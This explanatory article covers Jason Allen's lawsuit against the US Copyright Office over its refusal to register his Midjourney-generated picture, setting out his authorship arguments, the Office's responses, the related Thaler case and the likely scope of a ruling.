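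Allen called the disclaimer requirement "troubling", and it would have left him with much less than he wanted. His edits were mostly cosmetic, so a limited registration would not have covered the hall, the figures or the large round window. It could still have helped him against anyone selling exact reproductions, which would have included his edits. The Office says he could probably have obtained a limited registration, but he gave that up by insisting on registering the whole picture.

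### The copies and the lawsuit

Allen sued the Office and its director, Shira Perlmutter, in the federal district court in Colorado on 26 September 2024. He wrote in the complaint that copying had "crushed" his ability to make money from the picture since the final refusal. He gave two examples, without attaching a sum to either. A man in Australia had put the entire picture into his own artwork and written on Facebook that this wasn't theft, because Allen had never owned the rights. Someone else was offering an unauthorised reproduction on Etsy.

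The Facebook post is good evidence that the refusal encouraged at least one person to copy the picture. Neither example shows that Allen lost a sale, though he may well have. He also had more recourse than he implied. According to one of the court decisions quoted in his complaint, people can sue for infringement even after the Office has turned down their application. Allen would still have had to persuade a judge that he was the author, which is the same point he is now disputing with the Office.

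Allen changed lawyers in April 2025. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reported that his first lawyer asked to leave the case because Allen had been unable to pay all his legal bills, and that the judge initially refused. Allen then hired the lawyer who was representing Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist with his own case against the Copyright Office. Thaler's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* names that lawyer as Ryan Abbott.

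Unlike Allen, who claimed to be the author himself, Thaler tried to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* with his "Creativity Machine" as its only author. He stated that the machine had created the picture autonomously. In March 2025, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court ruled that a machine cannot be an author under the Copyright Act. As *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* (2025) explains, the court expressly left open how much AI a human author may use. The court also declined to consider whether Thaler himself was the author, because he had not properly raised that argument with the Copyright Office. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on 2 March 2026.

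Allen names himself as the author, so he can win his case even if Thaler's argument fails. Mondaq's *It Is Striking, It Is Award-Winning, Is It Entitled to Copyright Protection?* reports that Allen drew this distinction himself, presenting his prompts as the main creative contribution to the picture.

### Allen's arguments and the Office's answers

On 25 August 2025 Allen asked the court to decide the case without a trial. A government shutdown interrupted the proceedings that October. The Office filed its answer and its own request for judgment on 16 January 2026, and Allen replied on 27 February.

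Allen first argues that copyright requires little originality. In *Feist*, a 1991 case about a telephone directory, the Supreme Court held that even a slight amount of creativity is enough. In his motion, quoted in IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), Allen argues that nobody could call the picture "garden variety", since it "literally won a state art competition".

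The Copyright Office answered that it had never found the picture uncreative and does not judge artistic merit. It objects that Allen did not create most of what the picture contains. *Feist* also supports the Office here, because it limits protection to the parts of a work that are original to the author. Allen can therefore get a copyright in a small creative contribution, but that doesn't make him the author of the rest of the picture.

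Allen next argues that using a machine does not stop someone from being an author. He relies on *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony*, an 1884 case in which the photographer Napoleon Sarony sued a printing company for copying his portrait of Oscar Wilde. The Supreme Court upheld Sarony's copyright even though a camera had formed the image, citing creative choices such as Wilde's pose, the costume and draperies, and the lighting. In his motion, quoted in *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler*, Allen argues that courts should likewise look for the creative elements an author controlled, "not reasons not to" protect the work.

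The Copyright Office agrees that someone who uses a machine can still be an author. But it argues that the photographer Sarony decided what stood in front of the camera, and that there is nothing equivalent in Allen's account of his prompts, which did not even mention the number of people.

Other photography cases help Allen more. *Reconciling Copyright Originality for Photography and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes Judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1921 that "no photograph, however simple," can be unaffected by the author's personal influence. People hold copyright even in snapshots taken with hardly any thought. But even a careless photographer chooses where to point the camera, which records what is there, whereas Allen typed a description and Midjourney composed a scene that had never existed.

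In his complaint, Allen told the court that he had arranged the elements so that each performer wore a space helmet, and that Midjourney "simply followed" his instructions. No helmets are apparent in the finished picture. He also wrote that the program had sometimes ignored parts of his instructions altogether, which is more believable but helps his case much less.

Allen's third point is the work he put into the prompts. His motion says that he selected the scene, the elements and the tone, and refined the idea over 600 times. In the complaint he estimated that he spent 114.4 hours generating and reviewing images, allowing one minute for Midjourney to produce each of 624 grids and ten minutes for him to study it. He calculated this total from averages rather than a log, and it is well above the 80 hours reported in 2022. He compared himself to a film director who keeps asking a cameraman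 for another take, and noted that the world record for a scene with dialogue is only 148 takes.

The Copyright Office does not dispute that Allen used 624 prompts, but it argues that his choices of scene, tone and style are ideas, and copyright protects only the particular way someone expresses an idea. *Feist* rejected the theory that hard work alone earns a copyright, so the number of prompts matters legally only if the additional prompts gave Allen more control over the image. The Office thinks the repetition suggests that they did not, since he had to keep trying until Midjourney happened to produce something he liked.

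The Office compares Allen to a collector who commissions a painting, rather than to a film director. The collector gives the painter general directions, rejects several attempts and accepts one, but the painter is the author. Courts have treated other clients the same way. One builder gave a contractor a small sketch of the floor plan he wanted and then approved the finished drawings, but he was not their author.

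However, a person can be the author of a work without making it by hand. In another case, a man who assembled a series of maps and had a printing firm combine them could be the author of the result, because he had directed the work in specific detail and the printer only had to follow his instructions. Allen needs to show that his relationship with Midjourney was more like that man's with the printer. This is very difficult because he has kept his prompts secret, so nobody at the Office could compare what he asked for with what he got.

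### One prompt, twelve owls

The Office's clearest illustration is twelve jugs that Midjourney produced from the prompt "celadon owl pitcher". The user asked for a green owl jug, but that is only an idea, and anyone may make one. The details that vary from jug to jug are the expression that copyright could protect. The user's words were the same all twelve times, so those differences must come from Midjourney and the random noise it starts with.

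This is convincing for a three-word prompt. Allen's prompts were presumably longer, and each added detail would rule out some possible images. The Office answers that no written description can specify everything in a complex picture, and that Midjourney did not reliably follow the details in prompts. A request for a white bunny with "low ears" produced several bunnies with high ears and one with an ear missing. A much longer prompt for an elderly woman aboard a *Star Trek* ship produced a generic science-fiction setting and a woman who did not look elderly.

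The owl example leaves out Allen's choices among images. A user who picks one image from several makes a decision that the prompt did not determine, and Allen made hundreds of such decisions. The Copyright Office replies that approving an image is not the same as creating it. In a January 2025 report, quoted in The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence*, it rejected what it called "authorship by adoption". Allen conceded in a footnote to his motion that choosing a shell on a beach may not make someone its owner.

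### Luck and the photographer

Allen answers the objection about randomness by arguing that chance does not defeat a photographer's copyright. *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* quotes his argument that "luck-based creation has a long history of protectability" and that courts have never denied photographers copyright for lacking "sufficient control". He also cites a 1951 decision in which a court suggested that an engraver whose hand slipped at a clap of thunder could adopt the accidental result as his own.

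The Copyright Office replies that randomness doesn't prevent registration and matters here only as a sign of how much of the picture came from Midjourney. The engraver in the 1951 example at least made the mark himself, and the court didn't need the remark about thunder to decide the case. The Office adds that even a photographer doesn't own everything in the frame. In *Harney v. Sony*, a court held that a photographer's copyright did not cover the clothes, the pose or the church in his picture of a father and daughter.

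Allen's comparison with photographers is stronger than his comparison with engravers. A sports photographer can hold down the shutter, take 600 frames and publish the one in which everything happens to line up, and nobody would demand that the photographer disclaim the luck. The cases are not identical, because the photographer chose the position, the lens and roughly the moment, but the amount of control can be very small. If the court accepts that so little control is enough for a photograph, it will have to explain why hundreds of prompts and selections are not enough for a picture like Allen's.

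He also attacks the Office's test, which is whether a person or a machine conceived and carried out the "traditional elements of authorship", a phrase from a 1965 report by its then head. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Jason Allen v. Shira Perlmutter complaint* (2024) objects that no federal court has ever used the phrase in a copyright decision. Edward Lee, a law professor who filed a brief supporting Allen in September 2025, argued that the refusal contradicted the statute and copyright's long accommodation of "new methods for people to create". The Office says the phrase only restates what courts have required since *Sarony*. That may be right, but a judge who prefers the courts' own wording could reject the test without agreeing that Allen's prompts made him the author of the whole picture.

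The Copyright Office refused to register the picture on narrower grounds than many of Allen's arguments assume. It wanted a disclaimer because more than a trivial part of the picture was not his, and it complains that his motion hardly discusses this. To defeat that reason, Allen has to show that he authored nearly all of the picture, including the image Midjourney generated, and not just that some of it reflects his choices.

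### How far a ruling would reach

In January 2025 a judge moved the case to the court's docket for reviews of government agency decisions, over Allen's objection that he needed to gather evidence. In the order, reproduced by PacerMonitor, the judge noted that courts in these cases typically consider only the agency's own record. Allen could therefore have trouble introducing his prompts now, even if he decided to reveal them.

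Under a 2024 Supreme Court decision on which Allen relies, the judge must interpret the Copyright Act independently, including the meaning of "author". But courts generally accept an agency's findings of fact if it had reasonable evidence for them. This gives the Copyright Office an advantage on whether Allen's prompts controlled the picture, which is closer to a question of fact.

Even if Allen wins, he may not get a registration certificate. His complaint asked the court to order the Copyright Office to register the picture, but the Office argues that the court could only send the application back to be reconsidered. The Office might then refuse it again with a better explanation.

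The Copyright Office says the dispute does not concern newer tools that revise an image on instruction. A user of these tools can keep a hall they like while moving a figure or dimming a lamp, which is closer to what Sarony did in his studio. The Office has not conceded that this would make the user the image's author, but they would have an argument that Allen does not, because he had to accept or reject each picture whole.

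The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) described the case as still pending on 28 May, and there is no sign of a decision since.
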